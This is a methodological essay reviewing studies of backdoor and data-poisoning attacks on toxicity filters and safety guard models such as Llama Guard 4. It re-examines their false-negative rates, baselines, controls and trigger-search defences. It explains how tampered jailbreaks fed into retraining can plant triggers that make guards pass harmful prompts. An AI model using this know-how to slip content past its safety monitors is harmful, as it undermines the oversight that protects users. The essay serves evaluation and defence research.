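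The baseline also depends on the company's training settings. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the unpoisoned filter's LFR rose from 7.3% to 13.9%, while one result for the simplest version fell from 79.5% to 49.6%. Subtracting the matching 13.9% baseline from 49.6% gives an effect of 35.7 points, whereas using the old 7.3% baseline would give 42.3 points, overstating the effect by almost a fifth.

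The 7.3% baseline is hard to judge because the toxicity results include no FPR. If a third of the tweets are offensive and the added trigger doesn't affect the unpoisoned filter, the filter must flag about a quarter of harmless tweets to have both an FNR of 7.3% and a macro F1 of 80.2. Alternatively, the trigger may push the unpoisoned filter towards "toxic", in which case its FNR on ordinary tweets would be higher than 7.3%.

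The spam results show that the LFR can be badly misleading on its own. The simplest attack reached an LFR of 97.1%, but it also cut the filter's macro F1 on ordinary email from 99.0 to 41.0. If half of the messages are spam, a filter that passes everything would score about 33, so this attack mostly broke the filter rather than backdooring it. Another version kept the macro F1 at 98.8, but its LFR was 0.4%, the same as the unpoisoned filter's, so the attack failed. The strongest version reached an LFR of 57.8% with the same macro F1 of 98.8. It was the only real backdoor of the three, but a ranking by LFR would put the broken filter above it.

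Kurita and colleagues also used the LFR in a method for finding unknown triggers. They calculated the rate for every word in the vocabulary and looked for rare words with unusually high rates. The triggers stood out in the sentiment and toxicity filters, but less so in the spam filter, where the backdoor was weaker. They expected the method to work less well on more sophisticated triggers, such as ones made up of several words.

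### Triggers without an added word

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used sentence structure as the trigger, so searching the vocabulary would not reveal a single trigger word. They report an attack success rate (ASR) of almost 100%, comparable to attacks that insert text, and stronger resistance to defences. One of their datasets was OLID, the collection of tweets used in OffensEval. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) splits OLID into about 11,900 training, 1,300 validation and 900 test items. It reports an ASR of 99.1% and an accuracy of 82.5% on ordinary tweets for a sentence-structure attack that appears to be the one from *Hidden Killer*.

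A baseline matters more for this kind of trigger than for an added word, because the attacker has to rewrite the whole sentence. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras and colleagues (2025) found that changing features such as the style of chat models' answers alone raised the FNR of commonly used safety judges by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. But Shen and colleagues measured a baseline of only 3.76% for a sentence-structure trigger on offensive language.

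It is less certain that the rewritten items are still toxic. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), which uses the *Hidden Killer* attack as one of its three test attacks, describes the rewriting as preserving the meaning. But Tong and colleagues applied the same kind of rewriting to chatbot answers, and some of the results they print in the appendix to *BADJUDGE* are garbled and have lost much of their content. If toxic posts lose their insults in this way, the ASR overstates how well the attack works.

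### A guard model that starts at 45%

*BADJUDGE* is mainly about language models that grade other models' answers, and the guard model is one of its three short case studies. Tong and colleagues tampered with 10% of the guard's training data so that it would label toxic prompts as safe when a trigger was present, which raised the attack success rate from 45.03% to 82.87%.

A rise in percentage points doesn't directly give the share of the guard's protection that the attack removed. Take 1,000 toxic prompts. Before poisoning, the guard missed about 450 and caught 550. Afterwards it missed about 829. If none of the 450 moved the other way, the attack turned 378 of the 550 catches into misses, which is 68.8%. In general, under that assumption,

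share of catches lost = (poisoned rate − clean rate) / (1 − clean rate)

The 68.8% is a minimum. If the poisoned guard now catches some prompts it used to miss, it must miss more than 378 of the prompts it used to catch for its misses to total 829. Finding the exact share would require results for individual prompts.

This calculation changes how the guard result compares with the older results. The three toxicity-filter rows below all concern the simplest of the three attacks.

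| Test | Clean rate | Poisoned rate | Rise in points | Minimum share of catches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues, attacker has the company's data | 7.3% | 99.2% | 91.9 | 99.1% |
| Kurita and colleagues, attacker has other data | 7.3% | 74.2% | 66.9 | 72.2% |
| Kurita and colleagues, attacker has other data, changed training settings | 13.9% | 49.6% | 35.7 | 41.5% |
| Tong and colleagues, guard model | 45.03% | 82.87% | 37.84 | 68.8% |

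The guard result is weaker than the 74.2% above it by either of the last two columns, although the poisoned rate alone makes it look stronger. The last two rows have similar rises, but the attack on the guard removed a much larger share of the classifier's original detections because the guard was catching much less to begin with. Readers can calculate either measure when a paper reports both the clean rate and the poisoned rate.

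Tong and colleagues report the poisoned rate inconsistently. Their results table and conference poster give 82.87%, which the paper's introduction and conclusion round to 82.9% and 83%. The case study's text gives 83.9%, probably a slip, and the abstract gives 89%, which nothing else in the paper explains. The table is the most credible source because its columns are consistent with each other. If 89% were right, the rise would be 44 points and the minimum share of catches lost would be 80%.

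### How a 45% miss rate can accompany 92.7% accuracy

Before poisoning, the guard's accuracy on ordinary inputs was 92.72%, which seems high for a model that misses almost half of toxic prompts. The simplest explanation is that the test set contained few toxic prompts. If the guard also misses 45.03% of them without the trigger, those misses are part of its 7.28% total error, so at most about 16% of the prompts can be toxic.

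Tong and colleagues do not name the guard's test set or give its size in the main text or appendix, although they report using 6,980 queries in another case study. If both attack rates come from a single run over the same toxic prompts, the smallest number of prompts that could produce them is 362, with 163 misses before poisoning and 300 after. The test half of ToxicChat has about 360 toxic inputs among roughly 5,080, and on a set of that size the accuracies before and after poisoning would differ by a single prompt. The test set may therefore have been ToxicChat, but larger sets would also fit the attack rates. If it was ToxicChat, an accuracy of 92.72% is slightly worse than the roughly 92.9% that a classifier would get by labeling everything safe.

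The trigger could also account for part of the 45%. On a set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts, the unpoisoned guard might miss 7% of toxic prompts without the trigger and 45% with it. However, it isn't clear whether the starting rate was measured on triggered prompts. Tong and colleagues write that the ASR in their main experiments always uses triggered text, but the caption to the same results defines "before" as having no poisoning in either the grading model or the model that supplies the triggers. If the guard's 45.03% comes from prompts without the trigger, the rise of 37.84 points combines the effects of the poisoning and the trigger text. The four-cell comparison would separate these effects.

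Their general definition of ASR is the loose one, which also counts correct labels, so it allows a quite different reading. They point out that the rate can therefore start above zero. Suppose that 44% of the test prompts are harmless, and that the unpoisoned guard is wrong about 7% of the time on both harmless and toxic prompts. The ASR would then start at about 45%, and roughly nine-tenths of those "successes" would be harmless prompts that the guard correctly passed. A final ASR of 82.87% would mean that the poisoned guard misses about 70% to 75% of toxic prompts, so poisoning would have raised the miss rate by more than 60 points.

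The abstract and poster both describe the result as toxic prompts that the guard classifies as non-toxic, which favours the strict definition and the smaller effect. But the difference between 38 and 60 points is large, and a table with the numbers of toxic and harmless prompts would have shown which figure is correct.

### What the unchanged accuracy shows

The guard's accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed after poisoning, which is useful evidence that the attack didn't wreck the guard the way the simplest attack wrecked the spam filter. But the guard's behaviour on ordinary prompts could still have changed. Suppose a test set has 5,000 prompts, 350 of them toxic. If poisoning makes a guard miss 40 more toxic prompts and flag 40 fewer harmless ones, its accuracy stays the same, but its FNR rises by 11.4 points. When toxic prompts are rare, the FNR and FPR before and after poisoning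 are much more informative than accuracy.

Tong and colleagues also don't specify whether the guard's accuracy figure measures agreement with human labels or with another model's verdicts. In their main experiments, they define clean accuracy as agreement with GPT-4o-mini's scores. Their appendix defines it as agreement with the unpoisoned model, but that can't be the definition here, because the unpoisoned guard would then have scored 100%.

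The guard's stable accuracy isn't typical of the paper either. In the main experiments, which also poisoned 10% of the training data, changes in clean accuracy ranged from a gain of 12.5 points to a loss of 22.5. Those results are averages over three random seeds, and Tong and colleagues attribute some of the drops to chance. They mention no repeated runs for the guard, so its change of 0.02 points could partly be chance too.

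## Llama Guard 4 tested with AdvBench and three kinds of jailbreak

The tests of the older toxicity filters and of the guard model that started at 45% each used one kind of harmful text. Huang and colleagues tested their backdoored classifiers on plain AdvBench queries and on three sets of jailbreak variants, made with PAIR, Cipher and Crescendo. With the same trigger in both sets, one classifier missed 89% of the plain queries but 18% of the Crescendo variants.

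### A classifier that retrains on what it missed

Peng and colleagues designed their retraining method for companies that can't block every jailbreak in advance. The company looks for harmful answers the chat model has already given and traces each one back to its prompt. A language model then writes many variants of the jailbreak in that prompt, aimed at other harmful requests, and the company fine-tunes its classifier on these variants and ordinary user queries. Peng and colleagues then reset the classifier's threshold so that the system refused no more queries than before.

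The data for retraining comes from outsiders, some of whom may be attackers. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, an attacker submitted tampered jailbreaks, and some of the training examples derived from them planted a backdoor. The researchers write that Anthropic, one of Huang's two affiliations, uses the retraining method in its safeguards. But they tested Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard model, so the results don't measure how vulnerable Anthropic's own classifiers are.

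The harmless half of the 6,000 training examples came from WildChat, and the harmful half consisted of 1,000 jailbreak variants for each of the three methods. Each method started from 300 collected jailbreaks, so a single jailbreak produced 3.3 variants on average. In the main experiments the attacker controlled 18 of the 300 PAIR jailbreaks:

18 × (1,000 / 300) = 60 examples

These 60 examples make up the 1%, which Huang and colleagues call an upper bound because the tampering doesn't always carry over into the variants. Strictly, it is an upper bound only on average. Each jailbreak randomly gets three or four variants, so 18 of them could yield 54 to 72 examples, or 0.9% to 1.2% of the set. The tampering was also more concentrated than the 1% suggests, since it could affect about 6% of the PAIR examples.

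In these experiments, one crafted input expanded into three or four poisoned training examples, while the paper's impact statement warns that it can expand into hundreds. The warning better fits the setting in Peng and colleagues' work that uses the fewest examples, where the company has seen only one jailbreak of each kind and makes 1,000 variants from it. The number of poisoned examples an attacker gets from one input therefore depends on how many genuine jailbreaks the company has already collected, and the 1% result applies to a company with 300 per method.

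### False-negative rates on the four sets

The test used 100 AdvBench queries and 150 variants from each jailbreak method. Huang and colleagues built backdoors around three themes, labelled A, B and C in the table below. For A and B, they also tried a reworded trigger that did not appear in training. All rates are for Llama Guard 4 at a nominal poisoning rate of 1%, with the trigger present.

| Trigger | Route of the tampering | FNR on AdvBench | FNR on jailbreak variants |
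|---|---|---|---|
| A | Retraining, through PAIR jailbreaks | 96% | Shown only in a chart |
| A, reworded | Retraining, through PAIR jailbreaks | 98% | Shown only in a chart |
| A | Retraining, through Cipher jailbreaks | 91% | PAIR 74% |
| A, reworded | Retraining, through Cipher jailbreaks | 89% | PAIR 66%, Cipher 50%, Crescendo 18% |
| B | Retraining, through PAIR jailbreaks | 73% | Cipher 0%, the other two 22% to 66% |
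| B, reworded | Retraining, through PAIR jailbreaks | 98% | Cipher 41%, the other two up to 67% |
| C | Retraining, through PAIR jailbreaks | 87% | PAIR 55% |
| A and A reworded | Directly into the training set | 62% to 63% | 94% to 100% |

The abstract reports an FNR of up to 96%, but both reworded triggers reached 98% on AdvBench, so blocking the original trigger text would not have closed the backdoor. The abstract of an earlier workshop version by Huang and colleagues claimed that the attacks "flip nearly all target labels". The later abstract describes the flipping as near-complete only "in some cases", which is fairer because some results were as low as 0%.

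For theme C, the text also gives the FNRs of the clean control, which was retrained the same way but without the tampered jailbreaks. The control missed 6% of the AdvBench queries and none of the PAIR variants, so the poisoning effect is 81 percentage points on AdvBench and 55 on PAIR. The text doesn't specify whether the control's figures are for items with the trigger, but the accompanying chart plots the control with and without it. For themes A and B, the control's results appear only as bars.

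The control's 0% on PAIR came just after it had trained on 1,000 PAIR variants, all derived from AdvBench requests. AdvBench is so repetitive that held-out requests often resemble the training ones. The figure is a suitable baseline for measuring the damage from poisoning, but it is little evidence of how the classifier would handle a new kind of jailbreak.

Pooling the four sets would hide most of the information in the table. In the fourth row, the classifier missed about 290 of the 550 test items, an overall FNR of 53%. Only Cipher has an individual FNR close to that. Doubling the number of AdvBench queries would raise the overall FNR to about 58% with no change to the classifier.

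### Two routes and two rankings

For the comparison in the last row of the table, Huang and colleagues put the tampered examples straight into the training set, bypassing the model that writes the variants. On the plain AdvBench queries, this direct poisoning was much weaker, causing the classifier to miss 62% to 63% of them, compared with 96% to 98% when the same triggers were planted through retraining. On the jailbreak variants, direct poisoning did more damage than retraining, with FNRs of 94% to 100%. The AdvBench gap of more than 30 points on 100 queries is too large to be sampling error, so a researcher who tested only one kind of query would have reached a confident but incomplete conclusion about which attack is more dangerous.

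It isn't clear why the ranking reverses. Huang and colleagues suggest that the attack is particularly effective against the jailbreak methods that the classifier trains on. This fits the results for direct poisoning, but in every retraining condition with published figures, the plain queries got through more often than the jailbreaks. The dose may explain part of the pattern, because direct poisoning used the full 1% and the retraining route usually used less. But a larger dose should also have raised the FNR on the plain queries, which was lower under direct poisoning.

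The jailbreak variants generally received more trigger text than the plain queries, so some of the difference between their columns may come from the amount of trigger text rather than the kind of prompt. Comparing the two routes on the same set is safer than comparing plain queries with jailbreaks in the same row.

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with 86 million parameters, about 140 times smaller than Llama Guard 4. In the workshop version, they describe the retraining route as weaker on this model, affecting only Crescendo, while direct poisoning still shifted the FNR substantially. The backdoor therefore isn't limited to large guard models, but the success of the retraining route seems to depend on the classifier. Its effect on plain queries, the most striking result for Llama Guard 4, did not appear on Prompt Guard 2.

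The FNR on plain queries is probably also less worrying for a company whose chat model has had safety training. Such a model usually refuses a blunt AdvBench request by itself but may answer a jailbreak, so an FNR of 55% on PAIR could matter more than one of 87% on AdvBench. The experiments don't show whether it does, because they measure only the classifier's labels, whereas Peng and colleagues also had a chat model answer the prompts and a judge look for harmful answers.

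### The missing cell

Huang and colleagues report three of the four cells in the comparison described earlier: the clean control without the trigger, the clean control with it, and the poisoned classifier with it. They don't report the poisoned classifier's FNR without the trigger, which is needed to tell a backdoor from general damage to the classifier.

The closest evidence of how well a poisoned classifier catches jailbreaks without the trigger is the rule for ending training. Huang and colleagues trained each classifier until it reached at least 90% validation accuracy on every jailbreak method, then stopped before accuracy began to fall. This suggests that a poisoned classifier still catches roughly nine in ten jailbreaks without the trigger. But the main text describes the validation set as held out, while the appendix describes it as the collected jailbreaks used for retraining. If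 the appendix is right, the classifier had already trained on variants of those prompts. The rule also sets no minimum accuracy for plain queries, which had the highest false negative rates.

Other results in the paper help fill the gap for the jailbreak sets. With trigger B, the poisoned classifier caught all 150 Cipher variants, so poisoning is unlikely to have done much general damage there. For theme C, Huang and colleagues also tried a clumsy version of the trigger, which added related words to PAIR prompts without fitting them into the text. The poisoned classifier missed 14.7% of these prompts, and the clean control missed 5.3%. Unless the extra words made the poisoned classifier more likely to flag them, its FNR on untouched PAIR prompts is no higher than about 15%, far below the 55% with the full trigger.

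The plain queries have no such check. The lowest triggered FNR on AdvBench for a classifier poisoned through retraining is 73%, so based on the published rates, a classifier could have missed 60% of plain queries without a trigger.

The best evidence against that possibility comes from inside the model. For the classifier with trigger A, Huang and colleagues took the internal activations at the last word or word fragment of each prompt and averaged them separately over unsafe and harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction r at each layer:

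r = (mean over unsafe prompts − mean over harmless prompts) / length of that difference

The score of a new prompt with activation h is the projection h · r, and a high score means that the model represents the prompt as unsafe. From about layer 30 onwards, harmful prompts kept high scores, both on their own and with random text of the same length as the trigger added. Adding the trigger moved the scores sharply towards those of harmless prompts.

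The random-text condition is a good control that most studies of this kind lack. It shows that extra text alone doesn't cause the shift and, together with the untriggered scores, makes a real backdoor by far the most likely explanation. However, the harmful prompts in this analysis mix plain queries, PAIR and Cipher, and the analysis reports scores rather than labels. Running the poisoned classifier on the 100 AdvBench queries without the trigger would have given the missing number directly.

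### Whether the altered prompts were still harmful

The harmfulness check in an appendix covers the jailbreaks that the attacker submits for retraining. These must remain harmful for the attack to work, because otherwise the company would not collect them. A language model judged whether each one was harmful and whether it pursued the same goal as the original request. It classified 90% of untouched PAIR jailbreaks and 97% of tampered ones as harmful, and judged that 89% of the untouched ones and about 88% of the tampered ones kept the original goal.

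These rates are probably too high. The judge's instructions are to answer "harmful" at the slightest sign of possible misuse, and they count attempts to bypass safety measures as harmful. The tampering may itself look like such an attempt, which would explain why the judge rated altered jailbreaks as more harmful than the originals.

The test prompts had no comparable check after the trigger was added. This hardly matters for AdvBench, since the full request remains in the prompt. It matters more for the 55% on PAIR with theme C, because a language model rewrote the whole prompt to work the theme in.

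The paper prints one such prompt before and after the rewriting. The original uses a novel as cover for a question about making and selling counterfeit goods. The rewritten version moves the scene to an invented world and asks for methods that exist only there. Huang and colleagues say the rewriting preserves the harmful intent, but an answer seems unlikely to help a counterfeiter, so a classifier would arguably be right to label the prompt safe.

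The clean control flagged all of the PAIR prompts, so labelling errors here can make the poisoning effect look too large. In the earlier example, they made it look too small because both classifiers passed the harmless items. Here, when the poisoned classifier passes a harmless item, it is counted as a miss, while the control's flag on the same item is counted as a correct detection. Suppose 30 of the 150 rewritten prompts are no longer harmful and the poisoned classifier passes all 30. Its 83 misses would then include 30 correct decisions, and its true FNR would be 53 out of 120, or 44%. The poisoning effect would fall from 55 points to 44, which is still large.

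The control may have learned to recognise the style of PAIR prompts rather than their harm. The judge's figures suggest that about 10% of PAIR jailbreaks are no longer harmful, so around 15 of the 150 untouched PAIR test prompts should be harmless, but the control flagged those too. The four sets contain no harmless requests in the PAIR style that could test this.

### The false-positive side

Huang and colleagues also ran attacks to make classifiers flag harmless queries, and the measured damage again depends on the test set. To measure broad damage, they used four harmless sets: 1,000 WildChat queries, 1,000 from the later WildChat release, the 250 safe prompts in XSTest and 779 queries from LMSYS-Chat, another collection of real conversations. FPRs on these sets were 39% to 50% at a 5% poisoning rate. In the introduction, they claim an FPR of up to 88% on broad harmless traffic with only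 1% poisoning, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. To measure narrow damage, they used exam questions in different formats. Attacking one format at a 1% poisoning rate raised its FPR from about zero in the clean control to between 90.5% and 100%. Most other formats stayed near zero, though a few exceeded 20%. The contrast between test sets was sharpest for a classifier poisoned to flag programming tasks, which flagged every prompt from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, but no WildChat queries. A company that monitored false positives only on WildChat would have measured an FPR of zero.

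WildChat is also an easy test for these classifiers, since half of their training examples come from it. Peng and colleagues attribute part of their classifier's good performance on harmless queries to fine-tuning on WildChat, which the original guard model was probably never trained on.

None of these false-positive rates is for a backdoored classifier. Huang and colleagues report only FNRs for the backdoors, and they give no results for harmless queries that contain the trigger. They also don't mention resetting the threshold after training, which Peng and colleagues did. The threshold is unlikely to explain a gap of 81 points, but it could matter for the smaller effects on Crescendo and Cipher.

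The tests of defences leave a similar gap. Replacing the model that writes the variants with one trained to resist manipulation cut the FPR on law questions from 98% to 0%, but Huang and colleagues tried this only against a false-positive attack. They also tested a detector that screens incoming jailbreaks for tampering, which missed 10.3% of tampered jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of untouched ones. At that miss rate, about 2 of the attacker's 18 jailbreaks would get through, which corresponds to a poisoning rate of roughly 0.1%. The published FNRs are all for a 1% rate, so they don't show whether a backdoor survives at 0.1%.

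### How far the results would repeat

Huang and colleagues describe no repeated training runs for any of the backdoors. The order of the training examples and the choice of which jailbreaks get a fourth variant are random, so two classifiers trained in the same way could have somewhat different FNRs. The 150 items in each jailbreak set can be used to estimate the sampling error for one trained classifier, but not the variation between classifiers.

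The variety of conditions makes up for some of this. The backdoor worked with three themes, through two kinds of jailbreak, by both routes and, to some extent, on both classifiers. An accident of one training run could not produce all of these results. A particular figure, such as the 18% on Crescendo, is much less certain to come out the same if the experiment is repeated.

The false-positive experiments are a reason to be cautious about single figures. When Huang and colleagues targeted queries that mention one product, an attack with a batch size of 16 produced an FPR of 95% for the target and less than 12% for two rival products. With a batch size of 8, the FPRs were 97% to 98% for the targets and 30% to 56% for the rivals. The examples involve different target products, so the batch size may not be the only cause, but Huang and colleagues attribute the wider damage to it. An ordinary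 training setting can apparently change an attack's measured selectivity by 20 points or more, and the differences between the jailbreak sets for one backdoor are often no larger than that.

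## ToxScreen: the same test across many backdoored models

Huang and colleagues attacked only two classifiers, too few to show how much a backdoor's strength varies from model to model. *ToxScreen* is better suited to that question because it covers roughly 800 backdoored models, which Hughes and colleagues built on six base models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors have four aims, one of which is to make a model label harmful prompts as safe. An even split would put about 33 models in each combination of base model and aim, but the paper doesn't give the actual numbers.

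### Chat models acting as classifiers

The classifiers are ordinary chat models, not dedicated guard models. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's text, tells them to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned them on harmful questions from BeaverTails and harmless requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The poisoned examples were harmful questions that contained the trigger and were labeled "safe". They made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data. Most models got 10%, ten times the nominal rate in the Llama Guard 4 experiments. Every configuration has a matched clean control.

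The test set is 159 requests from HarmBench. Each classifier labels every request with and without the trigger. An attack succeeds if the reply is "safe". The match has to be exact, because a search for "safe" would also match "unsafe".

Under exact matching, a reply that is neither word doesn't count as a success for the attacker. Lelle (2026) made the opposite choice in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, counting every unreadable verdict as a miss. He backdoored classifiers for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an application's instructions. The right rule depends on whether the application blocks or passes a prompt when it gets no usable verdict. Hughes and colleagues don't report how many replies were neither word, so a low success rate in their table doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier flagged everything else.

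The ToxScreen models are chat models, so the results are limited evidence about guard models. A guard model has usually learned to recognise harm from a large labelled dataset before an attacker poisons it, whereas the ToxScreen models learned the labelling task and the backdoor together from not much more than a thousand examples. That may make the backdoor easier to plant, although the attack on Llama Guard 4 shows that a dedicated guard model can also be vulnerable. The chat models also output only a word, so the tester has no threshold to adjust and can't set the poisoned classifier and its control to the same FPR. The backdoor was tested under only one system prompt, and a differently worded instruction might give different results.

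The training labels are a smaller concern. The original BeaverTails labels also depend on the answers to the questions, and Hughes and colleagues don't mention relabelling them, so some questions marked "unsafe" in training may have been harmless.

### Results at six sizes

The table gives the strongest backdoor for each base model. Both rates come from the poisoned classifier.

| Base model | Parameters | FNR with the trigger | FNR without the trigger | Difference in points |
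|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | 100% | 13% | 87 |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 100% | 1% | 99 |
| OLMo-3 | 7B | 100% | 14% | 86 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 15% | 1% | 14 |
| Gemma-3 | 12B | 70% | 0% | 70 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70B | 96% | 8% | 88 |

Measuring the poisoning effect requires the clean control's FNR on triggered items, so the last column doesn't measure it. The controls appear in a chart from a separate experiment. For the 1B, 12B and 70B classifiers, Hughes and colleagues write that the matched control showed no effect comparable to the planted trigger's, so the trigger text alone probably explains little of the difference at those sizes. They also say that, where a backdoor worked, the rates without the trigger were close to those of a clean model. The 13% and 14% are therefore more likely to be ordinary misses than damage from poisoning.

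All 159 test items are harmful, so the false positive rate is unknown. The 12B classifier's 0% without the trigger could mean that it recognises harm very well or that it flags too much. Hughes and colleagues checked for side effects with four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, but the published chart covers only the other three aims, and the four tests wouldn't reveal excessive flagging anyway.

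The table does not establish that small models are easier to backdoor than mid-sized ones, because its rows also differ in model family and training method. The models come from four families. The 70B models were all trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices instead of changing all the weights, while the smaller models were trained either way. Within the Llama family alone, the rate goes from 100% to 15% and back to 96%.

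Results from other experiments are mixed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In Lelle's experiments, the larger model was easier to backdoor. At a poisoning rate of just under 2%, his 7B classifiers missed 85% of triggered injections on average, while a 1.5B classifier missed 1.7%. The three results come from different tasks and kinds of training, so they don't really contradict each other. But they do mean that a result at one size is a poor guide to another, and that operators should test the particular model they use.

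### The 8B exception and the strongest backdoor

The 8B result, a rate of 15% on 159 items, has a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 22%. This is far from the rates in the other rows, so chance variation in the test items does not explain it. The model does not resist backdoors in general either, because the same base model had the highest rate of the six, 82%, when the aim was to make it answer harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues offer no explanation.

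The cause may be an unlucky training run, because identical setups can produce very different backdoors. Lelle trained three poisoned classifiers on Llama-3.2-1B that differed only in their random seed, which controlled the starting weights, the order of the data and the choice of poisoned examples. The triggered FNR was below about 30% for one and up to 97% for another. But the ToxScreen paper reports a range of 2% to 15% over several backdoors in the 8B model, so a single bad run is unlikely to explain the result. A training setting that all of them shared could still be responsible.

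Reporting only the strongest backdoor makes the other rows look more uniform than the underlying models probably are. Suppose that a given kind of attack produces a strong backdoor only 10% of the time. With 33 independent attempts, the chance of at least one strong backdoor is

1 − 0.9³³ ≈ 97%

A row can therefore show 100% even when the attack nearly always fails. The attempts in ToxScreen aren't independent, and they differ in trigger and poisoning rate, but the bias is in the same direction. The table shows whether a strong backdoor is possible for a given base model, but an operator can't use it to estimate how likely a particular poisoning attempt is to succeed.

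The same choice makes the result for the 8B model more convincing, because if the best of several attempts reached only 15%, the others did no better.

This bias can be large even with far fewer attempts. Lelle's list of contributions gives an attack success rate of 58% for the 7B model at a poisoning rate of about 0.9%, but the full results show that this was the best of three seeds. The worst reached 3%, and the mean was about 26%.

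Picking the backdoor with the highest triggered FNR has a further problem. A classifier that lets through any altered prompt scores as well as one that responds only to its trigger, and the two rates in the table don't distinguish them.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

A company that downloads a classifier doesn't know the trigger, but it can search for one by adding candidate strings to harmful queries and looking for an unusually high FNR. Kurita and colleagues did much the same with their filters.

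Hughes and colleagues tried this with about 24,000 random entries from each model's vocabulary plus the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 held-out prompts, which required about 3.6 million labels per classifier, and ranked the candidates by success rate. Across all four aims, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

That is an optimistic estimate of what a real search would achieve, because the trigger was always on the list and the researchers inserted every candidate where they had put the trigger in training. A defender wouldn't know the position or whether the list included the trigger. Longer triggers are much harder to enumerate, since 24,000 vocabulary entries make 576 million ordered pairs, and a style of writing can't be listed at all. In a blog post on the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues say they expect this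 kind of search to fail on more sophisticated backdoors.

Even a classifier without a backdoor will produce a top candidate, and that candidate's FNR may look high. Suppose that every random string independently has a 10% chance of causing a miss on each prompt. The average FNR is then 10%, but with 150 prompts the highest of 24,000 candidates will reach about 21% by luck alone. A planted trigger with a rate of 15%, like the best one for the 8B model, would not stand out. A trigger's rate should therefore be compared with the highest rates among the other candidates, and Hughes and colleagues require it to exceed the level set by those rates.

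The planted trigger stood out for the classifiers built on the 1B, 12B and 70B models, with success rates between 83% and 100%. The 12B result is hard to reconcile with the earlier table, where the strongest backdoor for that model reached only 70%. The search may have used different prompts or a different trained model.

For the 7B classifier, the planted trigger ranked 23rd. That is in the top 0.1%, but a defender would have had no reason to choose it over the 22 strings above it. The earlier table gives this model a triggered FNR of 100%, which no other string can exceed. Unless the ranking broke a tie, the two experiments probably differ here too.

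Lelle turned the search into a test of whether a classifier is backdoored at all. One of his two statistics is the gap between the highest FNR in a set of phrases and the average:

gap = highest FNR − mean FNR

The other statistic is the mean itself. He applied both to 30 poisoned classifiers and 4 clean ones, all built on the same 1.5B model, and set the thresholds so that no clean classifier was flagged. With a list that included phrases similar to the trigger, each statistic flagged all 30 poisoned classifiers. When he removed every similar phrase, the gap flagged 25 and the mean 26, and the classifiers they missed had weak backdoors. Four clean classifiers are too few for the lack of false alarms to mean much. Even a test that wrongly flags half of all clean classifiers would pass four in a row about 6% of the time.

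Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that draws candidate triggers from training text the model has memorised, rather than from the whole vocabulary. It then looks for unusual internal activity when each candidate is present. The scanner detected 36 of 41 chat models with backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They didn't test safety classifiers, so it is unclear how well it would work when the planted output is a single, very common word.

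Their results also raise a question about scoring, because in one model the scanner found a string that set off the planted behaviour but looked nothing like the planted trigger. ToxScreen would count this string as a false positive, since it accepts only the planted trigger as correct. For a company deciding whether to deploy a classifier, a string that reliably gets harmful prompts through is a serious finding whether or not anyone planted it.

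### Why random insertions are a necessary control

Hughes and colleagues found that 97% of the random candidates in the search flipped the label of the classifier built on the 4B model, as its planted trigger did. They rightly call the trigger's first-place ranking "vacuous", even though this classifier has the largest difference in the table, 99 points, and looks like the cleanest backdoor of the six.

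The classifier misses 1% of plain harmful requests and 100% of those with the trigger, but the trigger itself explains little of that difference if nearly any added string has a similar effect. A company that ran only the plain HarmBench requests would think the filter was excellent, when adding a meaningless word to each request would show within minutes that it was useless.

The training data probably explains this. The harmful questions appeared either unaltered or with the trigger, so the rule "added text means safe" fit the examples as well as the intended rule did. The 4B model seems to have learned something close to this broader rule. The classifiers built on three of the other models apparently learned a narrower rule from the same kind of data.

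The four-cell comparison can't detect this. It needs a third column in which both classifiers label the same harmful items with the trigger replaced by random text of about the same length. The FNRs below are invented.

| | No addition | Random text | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| Poisoned classifier A | 3% | 6% | 98% |
| Poisoned classifier B | 3% | 95% | 98% |

The poisoning effect is 98 − 6 = 92 points for both poisoned classifiers, and both behave normally when nothing is added. The part that depends on the specific trigger is

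trigger-specific effect = (triggered FNR − random-text FNR of the poisoned classifier) − (the same difference for the clean control)

This gives (98 − 6) − (6 − 5) = 91 points for classifier A and (98 − 95) − (6 − 5) = 2 points for classifier B. Poisoning badly damaged both, but only A has a backdoor in the usual sense, because anyone can exploit B's weakness without knowing the trigger.

The clean control also needs to be tested with random text. If the clean 4B classifier also passed almost everything when a word was added, the cause would be the base model or the ordinary fine-tuning, and poisoning would have added almost nothing. Hughes and colleagues plot the clean controls but don't give the number for this classifier in the text. They also don't say how many of the roughly 150 prompts had to change label for a candidate to count among the 97%.

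Lelle's prompt-injection classifiers show what a more ordinary result looks like.

| Base model and seed | FNR with the trigger | Mean FNR with random phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, first seed | 30% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, second seed | 97% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, third seed | 90% | 19% |

The random phrases caused practically no misses in the clean controls on either base model, so all of the increase comes from poisoning. On Qwen, almost nothing activates the backdoor except the trigger and closely related phrases. On Llama, the poisoned classifier missed about a fifth of the injections containing phrases that were supposed to be irrelevant.

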